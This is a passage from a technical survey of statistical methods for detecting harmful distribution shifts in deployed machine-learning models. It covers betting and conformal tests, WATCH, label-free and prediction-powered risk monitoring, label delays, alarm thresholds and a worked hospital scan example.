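| Monitor | Guarantee on false alarms | Labels before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running risk | At most 5% ever | More than 10,000 |
| One betting test from the start | At most 5% ever | About 30,000 |
| New test at every scan | At least 100,000 scans apart on average | About 4,500 |
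| New test at every scan, with shrinking error budgets | At most 5% ever | About 8,700 |

The last row uses a modification from *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023), which gives the test that starts at case $n$ an error budget proportional to $1/n^2$. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, so it has no upper limit. For a monitor that will run for years, an occasional false alarm is usually better than a delay that keeps growing.

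Their main method starts a new confidence sequence at every case and raises an alarm when no single value of the risk lies in all of them. If the operator specifies the acceptable values in advance, the bound on the average delay does not depend on when the shift happens. For bounded losses this bound is of the order of $\ln(1/(\alpha\Delta))/\Delta^2$, where $1/\alpha$ is the guaranteed average run length and $\Delta$ is the size of the change, so halving the change at least quadruples the bound. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), even a method given both distributions exactly would need a delay of about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much they differ. For a jump from 6% to 10% this minimum is $11.5/0.0119$, or about 960 labels. The test in the table takes about 4,500 ($11.5/0.00253$) because it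 must also keep false alarms rare at an error rate of 8%, and 10% is harder to tell from 8% than from 6%.

Other versions don't need a set of acceptable values. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares a confidence sequence that runs forward from the first case with others that run backward from the latest. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) proves near-optimal delays for detecting any change between two unknown distributions. These methods are useful if nobody knows the normal error rate. But a test for any change in the mean also reacts to an improvement, so an operator who has defined harm should use that definition.

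### Conformal test martingales

Another group of methods bets on how unusual each new case is instead of on its loss. The operator chooses a score, such as the size of the prediction error, and uses it to rank the new case among earlier ones. The conformal p-value is roughly the share of cases with a score at least as high. If four of 99 earlier cases have larger errors than the new one, its p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05, chosen at random within that range.

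If the data have the same distribution throughout, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler can bet that small p-values will occur too often, for example by multiplying her wealth by $1.5 - p$ each time. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 1.46, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Her wealth is called a conformal test martingale. If the distribution doesn't change, Ville's inequality again limits the probability that her wealth ever becomes large.

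Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such tests do not separate harmful from benign shifts, even with a score based on the true labels. In their cloud simulation, they slowly raised the share of class 1 over a benign range and then, in a separate run, over a harmful one. The gambler's wealth behaved similarly in both. When a harmful shift was present from the first case, she won nothing, because the method compared shifted cases only with each other. Her wealth can also fall again after a shift, as the new distribution becomes the normal one.

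### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address part of this criticism. WATCH starts with a labeled source sample, so a shift at the start of deployment is detectable, and it tries to adapt to mild covariate shift instead of raising an alarm. It works in three stages:

1. It runs an ordinary conformal test on the labeled cases, together with a second conformal test that uses only the inputs.
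2. If the second test finds that the inputs have changed, WATCH trains a classifier to tell source inputs from new ones. It uses this classifier to give source cases that resemble the new inputs more weight when it calculates p-values.
3. It raises an alarm if the weighted p-values still come out too small or too large too often.

The null hypothesis is that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed and that the weights are correct. The general theory requires that a new case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Earlier versions of the paper left out this condition. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The condition holds for the covariate shifts that WATCH handles.

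The two tests together suggest a cause:

| Test on inputs only | Main test with labels | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, handled by the weights |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

This works for case 3, where the images stay the same and the errors rise. But a failure that changes both the inputs and their relation to the outcome, such as the broken join at the music-streaming service, would count as an extreme covariate shift. The team might then collect more data from the new inputs instead of repairing the join.

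On health-spending survey data with a harmless covariate shift, an ordinary conformal test raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH raised none and narrowed the model's prediction intervals. In a second experiment, the researchers brightened a growing share of photographs. WATCH adapted to slight brightening and raised an alarm when 70% of the photographs were strongly brightened.

Prinster and colleagues also measured how many cases passed between a concept shift and the alarm, and compared WATCH with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas at zero tolerance. The first two columns are for tests with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the others are for changepoint versions with an average run length of 20,000.

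| Dataset | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH, changepoint | Risk tracking, changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast in the first comparison, but the changepoint versions were much closer in speed and practically tied on the bike rentals. Part of the difference arises because risk tracking has to allow for uncertainty in the source risk and establish that the risk is higher, while WATCH only has to establish that something changed in a way its weights don't explain. Given enough labels, WATCH would also raise an alarm for a concept shift too small for any operator to care about.

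WATCH can also miss harm. In Case 2, hard scans become more common and the error rate rises to 10%. This is a covariate shift within the range of the source data, so the weights can account for it and WATCH would raise no alarm. Its prediction sets would grow and still contain the right answer at the intended rate. That is enough if doctors use the sets, but a hospital that relies on the classifier's single answer also needs to track the error rate.

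### An implementation in MAPIE

MAPIE, an open-source Python library for measuring the uncertainty of predictions, includes a risk-tracking tool based on the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. In MAPIE's example, *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the user first gives the tool labeled reference data. The upper bound on the error rate for these data is 8.0%, and a tolerance of 5 points sets the alarm line at 13.0%. The user then adds new labels in batches of 25, and the tool raises an alarm when the lower bound on the error rate for the new data rises above that line.

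In streams of 800 cases, the tool raised no alarm when there was no shift, and it detected both a sudden shift halfway through and a slow drift. Slow drift typically takes longer to detect, according to the MAPIE documentation. Each scenario was run only once, which is too few to estimate the tool's power. Users can also set the alarm threshold directly, for example to a fixed ceiling. The tool needs some labels, and the documentation refers users to other methods for streams with few or none.

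### Delayed labels

All these methods measure detection delay in labels, but an operator needs to know it in days. If 100 labels arrive per day, each 60 days after its prediction, a monitor that needs 1,200 post-shift labels raises its alarm 72 days after the shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that rules such as the EU AI Act require continuous monitoring and assume that outcome data exist, even where labels take months to arrive.

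*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested how label delay affects an alarm that goes off when the precision of a classifier for mental-health data drops by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the damage began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for such outcomes, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

A label delay that is the same for every case only postpones the alarm, but one that depends on the outcome also biases the error estimate. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 one-year loans, of which 60 will default, spread evenly over the year. After six months, the lender knows of 30 defaults and no completed repayments. If the monitor uses each label as it arrives, the observed error rate is 100%. The betting guarantee also fails, because it requires the expected loss on the next label, given the past, to be at most the limit.

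The lender can avoid this by using the same question and waiting time for every loan. It could ask whether each borrower misses a payment within 90 days, and wait until day 90 to add each answer. This outcome is less informative than full repayment, so the lender should check on old loans that the two rise and fall together.

### Selectively observed labels

Operators also often choose which cases to label. Suppose the hospital's classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 scans, and every flagged patient has a biopsy. The hospital also labels a random 450 of the other 9,000 scans, or 1 in 20. It finds 200 errors among the flagged scans and 20 among the others. The error rate among labeled scans is $220/1{,}450$, or 15.2%, well above the 8% ceiling. But each error in the random sample represents 20 scans, so the estimate for all scans is

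$$\frac{200 + 20 \times 20}{10{,}000} = 6\%.$$

The hospital can use the betting game with these weights if it divides both the weighted losses and the limit by 20, the largest possible weighted loss, so that the losses stay between 0 and 1. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, compared with 0.24 if the hospital had labeled every scan, so harmful shifts take longer to detect. Sampling more of the unflagged scans helps most, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from them.

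This correction requires the hospital to know each case's probability of being labeled, which must never be zero. A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts. It can track the error rate among them, but if good applicants start to look like bad ones, the lender will reject them and never learn that the model was wrong. To detect this, it would have to accept a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model rejects and bear the cost of the loans that fail.

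## Tracking error over time with few or no labels

With a betting test, the hospital needed about 800 labels to detect case 3, and a lender may wait a year for that many. Two newer methods adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk-tracking algorithm to streams with fewer labels. The quantile detector uses a second model's estimates of the error instead of target labels. Prediction-powered risk monitoring needs labels for a few randomly chosen cases and uses a second model only to make the error estimate more precise.

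### The quantile detector

In Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, a second model learns to predict the first model's error on each input. An operator could average these predictions over the deployment data and track the average with a confidence sequence, as if they were true errors. But this works only if the predictions are accurate on the target, which nobody can check without labels. The quantile detector therefore only counts how many inputs have a high estimated error:

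1. Choose a threshold on the true error, above which an error counts as high, and another on the estimated error, above which the detector flags the input.
2. On labeled source data, try a grid of threshold pairs. Keep the pairs for which at most 20% of flagged cases have a low true error, and pick the one that flags the largest share of high-error cases.
3. During deployment, track the share of inputs flagged so far, and subtract the share of source cases that the detector flags despite a low error.
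4. Raise an alarm when a lower confidence bound on this difference exceeds an upper bound on the source share of high-error cases by more than the tolerance.

Step 3 relies on the following chain, where $P_T$ is an average over all deployment data so far:

$$P_T(\text{high}) \ge P_T(\text{flagged, high}) = P_T(\text{flagged}) - P_T(\text{flagged, low}) \ge P_T(\text{flagged}) - P_S(\text{flagged, low}).$$

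The first inequality always holds. The second is an assumption that wrongly flagged cases are no more common on the target than on the source. If it holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level for every tolerated shift. Harm here means a larger share of high errors rather than a higher average error, but the two are the same when every loss is 0 or 1.

This rule has little power because it ignores high-error cases that the second model misses. Amoukou and colleagues add a more sensitive rule, which compares the same lower bound with the share of source cases that are both flagged and high-error. Its guarantee covers only errors among flagged cases, so the rule could raise an alarm if errors moved from unflagged to flagged cases while the total stayed the same. The published results are mostly for the sensitive rule, since the first rule detected no shift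 in one of the four datasets.

### Why a weak error estimator can be enough

The second models in these experiments predicted the error poorly, with an R-squared (the share of the variation in the error that a model explains) below 0.3. But the detector only needs the second model to rank most high-error cases above most low-error ones. The chosen thresholds flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. On the shifted data, usually less than 25% of the flagged cases had a low error, although the share sometimes reached 40%.

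A low R-squared can also be the highest possible with the information a model has. Suppose the hospital's second model uses only the type of each scan, and correctly estimates an error rate of 4% for type A and 24% for type B. The variance of its estimates is $0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.18^2 = 0.0036$, and the variance of the errors is $0.06 \times 0.94 = 0.0564$, so its R-squared is about 0.06. But in case 2, where type B becomes more common, its average estimate rises from 6% to 10%, exactly as the true error rate does. R-squared is low because scan type doesn't show which type B scans the classifier will get wrong, but the error rate doesn't depend on which ones they are.

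### When the assumption fails

Now suppose the hospital flags every type B scan, even though this threshold fails the 20% limit in step 2 because the classifier gets 76% of these scans right. These wrongly flagged scans make up 7.6% of the source. With unlimited data, the lower bound on the error rate is the share of type B scans minus 7.6 percentage points.

In case 2 the bound is 22.4%, although the true error rate is 10%. The alarm is correct only because the shift happens to be harmful. If type B rose to 17% of scans, the true error rate would be 7.4%, within the hospital's 8% ceiling, but the bound would be 9.4%. The hospital would get a false alarm, and collecting more data would make that alarm more certain.

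If a flagged group grows while its error rate stays the same, the number of wrongly flagged cases generally grows in proportion. The assumption therefore fails under the covariate shifts that the detector is meant to catch. The 20% limit keeps the effect small. If one flagged case in five has a low error, each additional point of correctly flagged cases comes with a quarter of a point of wrongly flagged ones, so the detector overstates the rise in errors by a quarter.

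Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in about half of their shifts and otherwise usually failed by less than 1 percentage point. The tolerance is the more relevant comparison for this excess, because 1 point uses up half of a 2-point tolerance. They instead compare the excess with their limit of 0.2 on false alarms and call it very small.

### Results without target labels

The larger experiment used four tabular datasets, on house prices, bike rentals, credit and health. Amoukou and colleagues created more than 7,000 shifts by removing most of the cases on one side of a feature's median, or all the cases in one category, from the training data and gradually bringing them back during deployment. They also trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000, then applied each model to the other states and to years up to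 2018. The tolerance was zero in both experiments.

| | Quantile detector | Average of estimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shifts, power | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Simulated shifts, false-discovery proportion | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Census data, power | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Census data, false-discovery proportion | 0.019 | 0.19 |

The false-discovery proportion is the share of alarms raised for shifts that are not harmful. Unlike the false-alarm rate, it depends on how many shifts are harmful. In the simulations, a shift counted as harmful if the same detector would have raised an alarm given the true errors. By this standard, 2,971 shifts were harmful for the quantile detector and 1,218 for the detector based on the average. A rough calculation that pools the four datasets gives false-alarm rates of about 7% and 9%, a much smaller difference than the one between their false-discovery proportions of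 0.11 and 0.41.

The simulations also favor the method because all the harm came from groups that were rare in the training data, and a second model can easily learn to recognize such groups. The census results are better evidence because the shifts are natural. In the census data, the quantile detector missed about half of the harmful shifts, though some of those it missed may have been tiny, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

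The paper also compares the quantile detector with Detectron, the disagreement test described earlier, on the health data. With 2,000 new records, Detectron had a power of 0.96 and a false-discovery proportion of 0.61, compared with 0.40 and 0.02 for the quantile detector. Detectron also raised an alarm on 1,126 of 1,700 unshifted batches of 100 records. Its calibration should keep that share near 5%, so the setup was probably faulty, and the comparison is weak evidence against Detectron.

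### Models that adapt during deployment

So far we have assumed that the deployed model stays fixed. But some models update themselves on the unlabeled inputs they receive, which is called test-time adaptation. TENT, for example, adjusts a classifier to make its predictions on each new batch more confident. This can help with noisy images, but it can also make the model collapse and give the same answer for every input.

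*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends label-free tracking to models that are updated during deployment. The method averages the risk of the model's successive versions, each on the data it handled, and compares this average with the original model's source risk. It flags an input when the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, is above a threshold, so it needs no separate error estimator.

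TENT lowers this uncertainty over time whether or not the answers improve, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs. So after each update, the monitor runs the current model on 1,000 labeled source cases and picks the threshold that best separates the model's errors from its correct answers.

Their assumption is also weaker. It allows wrongly flagged cases to become more common on the target, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of high-error cases that the monitor fails to flag there. At the hospital, this would allow type B to rise from 10% to 14.5% of scans, whereas the original assumption allows no rise.

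Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods on three sets of images, tolerating a rise in error of up to 5 points. The monitor raised no alarm on unshifted photographs, or on satellite images whose error rose but stayed within the tolerance. On photographs with heavy noise, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps. The quantile detector, which they modified for comparison, missed the heavy noise for three of five models. Its assumption failed in nearly every setting, which is unsurprising because it was designed for models that don't change.

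They also made a model collapse by setting TENT's learning rate too high, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. The monitor relies on the collapsed model's own confidence, but recalibration probably explains why it still worked. If the current version of the model gets most of the labeled source cases wrong, the best threshold flags almost everything.

For methods that adapt only the model's last layer, uncertainty varied too little between inputs, and the monitor missed severe shifts. Measuring how far an input's features lie from those typical of the nearest class worked better. The operator therefore has to match the signal to the adaptation method, and cannot check without target labels that the assumption holds for that signal.

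### Adding a few labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* removes the assumption by labeling a small random sample. At each step the operator has $n$ labeled cases and $N$ unlabeled ones. A second model guesses the label of every case. Let $\ell$ be a case's true loss and $\tilde\ell$ its loss if the guess were the right answer. The estimate of the current risk is

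$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}} \tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}} \left(\ell_i - \eta\,\tilde\ell_i\right).$$

The first term has little random error because it uses many cases, but it is biased wherever the guesses are wrong. The second term corrects this bias. Both samples come from the same distribution, so the guessed losses cancel on average and leave the true risk, however bad the guesses are. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses. At $\eta = 0$, the estimate is the ordinary average loss over the labeled cases.

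The weight with the lowest variance is

$$\eta^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ell, \tilde\ell)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\tilde\ell)}.$$

This is zero if the guessed losses are unrelated to the true ones. The operator can estimate it from recent steps, but using the current step's data could bias the estimate.

The alarm rule is from Podkopaev and Ramdas, with these estimates replacing the average labeled losses. Under any tolerated shift, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, with no assumption about the second model. But, as in an audit, the labeled cases must be a random sample of the same stream.

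### Case 3 with and without labels

Suppose the hospital runs a second model on all its scans, and the model's predictions differ from the classifier's on 5% of type A and 25% of type B, or 7% overall. The hospital has 10,000 unlabeled scans and a random sample of 400 labeled ones, and it sets $\eta = 1$. On the source, we expect the classifier to be wrong on 24 of the 400 labeled scans and the two models to differ on 28. The correction is $(24 - 28)/400$, or −1 percentage point, so the estimated error rate is $7 - 1 = 6\%$.

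In case 3 the images are the same as before, so the two models give the same answers and still disagree on 7% of scans. But the new labels show that the classifier is wrong on 42 of the 400. The correction becomes $(42 - 28)/400$, or +3.5 points, and the estimate is 10.5%.

The table gives the expected figures for all three cases. The second and third columns are for the quantile detector that flags every type B scan.

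| | Scans flagged | Lower bound without labels | Contradictions on unlabeled scans | Correction from labels | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and case 1 | 10% | 2.4% | 7% | −1 | 6% | 6% |
| Case 2 | 30% | 22.4% | 11% | −1 | 10% | 10% |
| Case 3 | 10% | 2.4% | 7% | +3.5 | 10.5% | 10.5% |

In case 3 the quantile detector has the same figures as on the source, so, like every label-free monitor, it cannot detect the change. The contradictions on the unlabeled scans are also the same, so the prediction-powered estimate rises only because of the 400 labels. In case 2 the whole rise comes from the unlabeled scans.

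The unlabeled scans therefore add less precision in case 3. Suppose that in every case the second model contradicts the classifier on 7% of scans, and the classifier is wrong on 5 of those 7 percentage points. On the source, adding the second model lowers the standard error from 1.2 points to 0.9, about what 690 labels alone would give. In case 3 it lowers the standard error only from 1.5 to 1.4, about what 490 labels alone would give, because the second model's guesses contain no information about the new errors.

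### How many labels this saves

The paper's experiments used one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases per step, so raising the alarm one step earlier saves one label. In the first experiment, a network classified small photographs while the noise in them gradually increased, and a much larger network supplied the guesses. The running risk passed the limit at step 600. Monitoring with labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800, and prediction-powered monitoring at about step 760. In a second version, which used the squared loss and took the guesses from the classifier's own output, prediction-powered monitoring raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone.

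In another experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The running risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. With a stronger second model, GPT-4.1, supplying the guesses and with an adaptive weight, the alarm came at step 450. The savings in these tests were mostly around 5% of the labels, and up to about 15% with the best second model.

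These savings are smaller than the fall in variance would suggest, because the estimate can range from $-\eta$ to $1+\eta$ instead of from 0 to 1, and the confidence sequence has to allow for this wider range. For the hospital in case 3, with an 8% ceiling, a 5% false-alarm rate and 25 unlabeled scans per label, the paper's approximate formula gives a detection delay of about 1,060 labels without the second model and about 990 with it, even though the best weight cuts the variance by almost 30%. If the second model is poor, the method performs about as well as labels alone with the adaptive weight, but can perform worse than labels alone with a fixed weight.

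The small labeled sample did better than label-free monitoring in this comparison. In the photograph test, the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm. However, the test monitored a fixed network, and Schirmer and colleagues had already found that their assumption can fail for a fixed model because its threshold never changes.

If labels arrive only at some steps, the paper uses its label-free bound for the others. This still detected harm sooner than labels alone, but the guarantee again depends on the assumption about wrongly flagged cases. An operator could avoid relying on that assumption by using longer steps, so that each contains at least one randomly chosen label.

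Other researchers have combined occasional labels with betting. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains an auxiliary model to predict the deployed model's errors and uses those predictions to improve a gambler's bets against the claim that the risk is acceptable. On forest-type data, the method rejected a false claim much faster than a test using only the labeled cases. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), on medical AI, chooses which cases to label and which of several other models to consult for each. It produces a confidence interval for performance and notes that label-free detectors can warn of a change but can't measure how large the loss is.

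### Letting the inputs decide when to label

A monitor can also switch to intensive labeling when the inputs look shifted, as Cao (2026) proposes in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*. Alarms in this design depend only on the labels, so an input shift can't cause one by itself. This matters because similar shifts can have opposite effects on error. In Cao's census example, a model trained in California has an error rate of 17.1% there. South Dakota and Washington, DC, differ from California by similar amounts in their average inputs, but the model's error rate is 27.8% in South Dakota and 14.9% in DC.

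The trigger avoids a delay that occurs when a rule decides when to label using only past labels. If the hospital labels every hundredth scan, a shift that starts just after one label goes unobserved for the next 99 scans. Cao proves that, when false alarms must be rare, every such rule has a worst-case wait of at least about $1/b$ cases, where $b$ is the share of cases the budget allows it to label. Gathering evidence takes further time.

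On two census tasks with budgets between 0.2% and 1%, the best of three label-only designs took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the trigger to detect harmful input shifts. The gap was widest at the smallest budget.

Cao also simulated the equivalent of case 3, raising the error without changing the inputs. On the commuting-time task with a 0.2% budget, the trigger alone raised no alarm within 200,000 cases in any of the 500 runs. A rule based only on past labels failed to raise one in 2 runs, and a hybrid that splits the budget between the two failed in 49. The hybrid is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect.

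The trigger can request far too many labels when a shift is benign. In DC, where the model does better than in California, the trigger requested more than 99% of the labels, because its budget applies only while the inputs look like the source. At the hospital, the harmless new scanner in case 1 could likewise make the trigger request a label for almost every scan. Cao tested a version that resets the trigger after checking the labels, and it requested fewer labels on the income task. A hospital with a fixed number of radiologists would also need a firm limit on labels per week, which would slow the detection of harmful shifts.

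## Setting alarm thresholds and responding to alarms

An alarm helps only if somebody investigates it, and investigations take staff time. The right threshold therefore depends on how often harmful shifts occur and how much damage a missed one does, as well as on the monitor itself.

### The share of alarms that are true

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD, their disagreement test for pretrained tabular models, on seven benign and eight harmful shifts. Alone, it detected 80% of the harmful shifts and raised no alarm on 50% of the benign ones. The two-signal version, which also requires a drop in the model's confidence, detected 77% and raised no alarm on 83%. On average, the confidence signal alone detected 97% of the harmful shifts and raised no alarm on 76% of the benign ones.

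The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common each kind of shift is. If benign shifts are $r$ times as common as harmful ones, $d$ is the share of harmful shifts detected, and $s$ is the share of benign shifts without an alarm, then

$$\text{share of true alarms} = \frac{d}{d + r(1-s)}.$$

Suppose a team meets ten benign shifts for every harmful one. The table gives the results for 100 harmful and 1,000 benign shifts.

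| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of true alarms | Harmful shifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 80 | 500 | 14% | 20 |
| Confidence alone | 97 | 240 | 29% | 3 |
| Both signals | 77 | 170 | 31% | 23 |

If harmful and benign shifts were equally common, 62% of CALD's alarms would be true instead of 14%. A team can estimate its own ratio of benign to harmful shifts by recording what each investigation finds. For example, if it uses both signals and one alarm in five is true, benign shifts are about 18 times as common as harmful ones.

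Confidence alone does better than CALD alone in every column, but this result depends on the test data, in which all eight harmful shifts lowered the network's confidence. Monitoring confidence would miss a shift that left the network confidently wrong. Alarm rates also varied widely between datasets. CALD alone raised an alarm on every batch of the credit default data, where the shift is benign, but on only 29% of batches of the heart disease records, where it is harmful. A team usually monitors one data stream, so its own rates could be far from the averages in the table.

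### Choosing a rule by cost

We can compare the rules by expressing the loss from a miss as a multiple of the cost of one investigation. This loss is what an alarm would have prevented, minus the cost of the remedy.

Requiring both signals saves 333 investigations compared with CALD alone, but misses three more harmful shifts. CALD alone is the better of the two only if missing a harmful shift is worse than running about 111 investigations. Adding confidence alone as a third option changes the choice, as this table shows.

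| Cost of a miss, in investigations | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 3.2 | No monitor |
| 3.2 to 4.5 | Both signals |
| 4.5 to about 250 | Confidence alone |
| More than about 250 | Investigate every shift |

In case 2 of the hospital example, where hard scans become more common, the extra errors cost \$80,000 before the next review. The investigation and remedy together cost \$40,000. If the investigation costs \$4,000 and the remedy \$36,000, a miss costs $80{,}000 - 36{,}000 = 44{,}000$ dollars, or as much as 11 investigations. A hospital whose monitors had these rates should use confidence alone, even though 71% of its alarms would be false.

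### Combining several monitors

If a team raises an alarm whenever any one monitor does, it needs a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms. It can avoid the correction by requiring all monitors to agree, as the two-signal version of CALD does, but it will then miss more harmful shifts.

One harmless change can set off several monitors, so the number of alarms is a limited guide to harm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* combined four label-free monitors on 1.37 million loans into a severity score, which rose from 0.583 to 0.833 to 1 as more of them reacted. The paper proposes matching the response to the severity, from more manual review to a full rollback of the model. But in later years, ordinary drift alone pushed the score to its maximum, because the monitors all use the same inputs and model outputs.

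It is better to give the monitors different roles. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for separate tests of whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen. An alarm from the data-change test can start an investigation, and the team can then use labels to decide whether to change the model.

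### Alert fatigue

Engineers who receive too many false alarms stop reading their alerts. In the interviews with machine-learning engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), false alarms were the most frequently discussed problem with data checks. Teams often set alerts on every input and output column, so on most days something crossed a threshold. One engineer ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could remember only one critical alert in years. Another company put two people on every on-call shift because new staff could not tell which alerts mattered. It also built a model to predict which alerts engineers would act on. Such a model learns from engineers' past responses, so it could suppress useful alerts like those they had wrongly ignored.

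No company in the study had solved the problem of setting alarm thresholds. The interviews describe engineers' experiences but don't measure how often harmful shifts went unnoticed as a result. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) also describes teams that ignore or disable their monitors after repeated alerts they can't act on.

Some of these alarms come from poor settings. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data without drift. With a threshold of 0.2, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300, which agrees with the index's known inflation in small samples. The results for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are less convincing. It raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, with or without a correction for testing many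 features. Without the correction, 14 independent tests at the 5% level would raise one on about half of the days, so the simulation may not have tested all the features separately.

### Investigating an alarm

A team can investigate an alarm in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Check for data faults, such as missing values, changed units, failed joins and late deliveries.
2. Find out which inputs and model outputs have changed, and in which groups of cases.
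3. Label some of the cases that look most unlike the source.
4. Label a random sample of the recent cases.
5. Keep, recalibrate, restrict, retrain or withdraw the model.

The first step needs information from outside the model. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a website whose logs show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. The drop raises a drift alarm for a model that predicts which users will leave. It could be temporary and harmless, a real change in the market, or a fault in the logging. The alarm looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check recent software releases and compare the logs with another record of visits.

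In the second step, the team compares the changes across sites, devices and customer groups. If only one site has changed, the team knows where to look for the cause. Unchanged outputs suggest that the model is ignoring the input change, but the team still needs labels because the outcomes may have changed.

### Labeling the most suspicious cases

Rabanser and colleagues propose a way to choose the cases for the third step. They train a classifier on half of each dataset to distinguish source inputs from new ones, then apply it to the other half. They label the new cases that it most confidently classifies as new, and treat the shift as harmful if the deployed model's accuracy on these cases is much lower than its accuracy on the source data.

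Checking the most suspicious inputs first finds concentrated failures quickly. In the earlier example, the classifier gets all of a clinic's new scans wrong, and these make up 3% of the total. If they are easy to recognize, the 100 most suspicious scans would all be of this kind, while a random sample of 100 would contain about three.

But the most suspicious cases are not a random sample, so their error rate can be very different from the overall rate. In case 1, a new scanner harmlessly brightens every image by half a standard deviation. If brightness is the only visible difference, the 100 most suspicious of 10,000 new scans are the brightest ones. Type B scans are naturally brighter, so they make up about 56% of these 100, compared with 10% of all scans. The classifier gets about 15% of the 100 wrong, although its overall error rate is still 6%, so the hospital would wrongly conclude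 that the scanner did harm.

Rabanser and colleagues report that their method correctly separated harmful from harmless shifts in their experiments. They also found that labeling 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples than the total sample was enough to approximate the accuracy on new data. This is encouraging for image corruptions like theirs, but the accuracy estimate is still biased when the suspicious cases are harder or easier than the rest.

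The random sample in step 4 corrects this. The hospital can combine the two samples if it weights each by the share of scans it represents. With the clinic's new scans, suppose it labels all 300 of the suspicious scans and a random 208 of the other 9,700. If the classifier gets all of the first group and 6% of the second wrong, the estimated error rate is

$$0.03 \times 100\% + 0.97 \times 6\% \approx 8.8\%.$$

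This estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it can't show that the overall error rate is above the 8% ceiling. But the hospital can stop using the classifier on the clinic's scans without waiting for more labels.

### Choosing a response

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Error is within the tolerance | Keep the model and record the change |
| A data fault | Repair the data and redo the affected predictions |
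| Predicted risks are too high or too low, but the ranking is still good | Recalibrate |
| The errors are concentrated in a recognizable group | Restrict the model to other cases |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | Collect new labels and retrain |
| Errors are widespread and there is no quick remedy | Withdraw the model |

If the team keeps the model, it can add the new data to the input monitor's reference so that the same harmless change doesn't raise another alarm. It should not reset the error benchmark, because if it did so at each review, the error rate could rise by slightly less than the tolerance every time without ever raising an alarm.

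Retraining is a common response, but none of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described a scientific method for deciding how often to do it. One company retrained daily so that no model could be out of date for more than a day. This requires fresh, correct labels, and any fault in the data would carry over into the new model. Some companies keep an older or simpler model to fall back on. That helps if the latest version is faulty, but if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the older model will usually be wrong too.

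A model designed to withstand drift still needs monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN trained on simulations of gradually changing data. On the eight harmful shifts, its accuracy on the new data averaged 2.2 points lower than the ordinary version's. It did better on two datasets and worse on six, so a team should check any replacement model on recent labeled cases before using it.

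### A monitor for the hospital

The hospital receives 10,000 scans between reviews and tolerates an error rate of up to 8%. Suppose it uses four checks:

- a count of scans by scanner and by sending clinic, with an alarm for any new source;
- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap in image brightness, with a threshold of 0.10;
- the share of scans on which the classifier's uncertainty is high, with a threshold of 11.6%;
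- a random sample of 800 labeled scans, with an alarm if the classifier gets at least 78 wrong.

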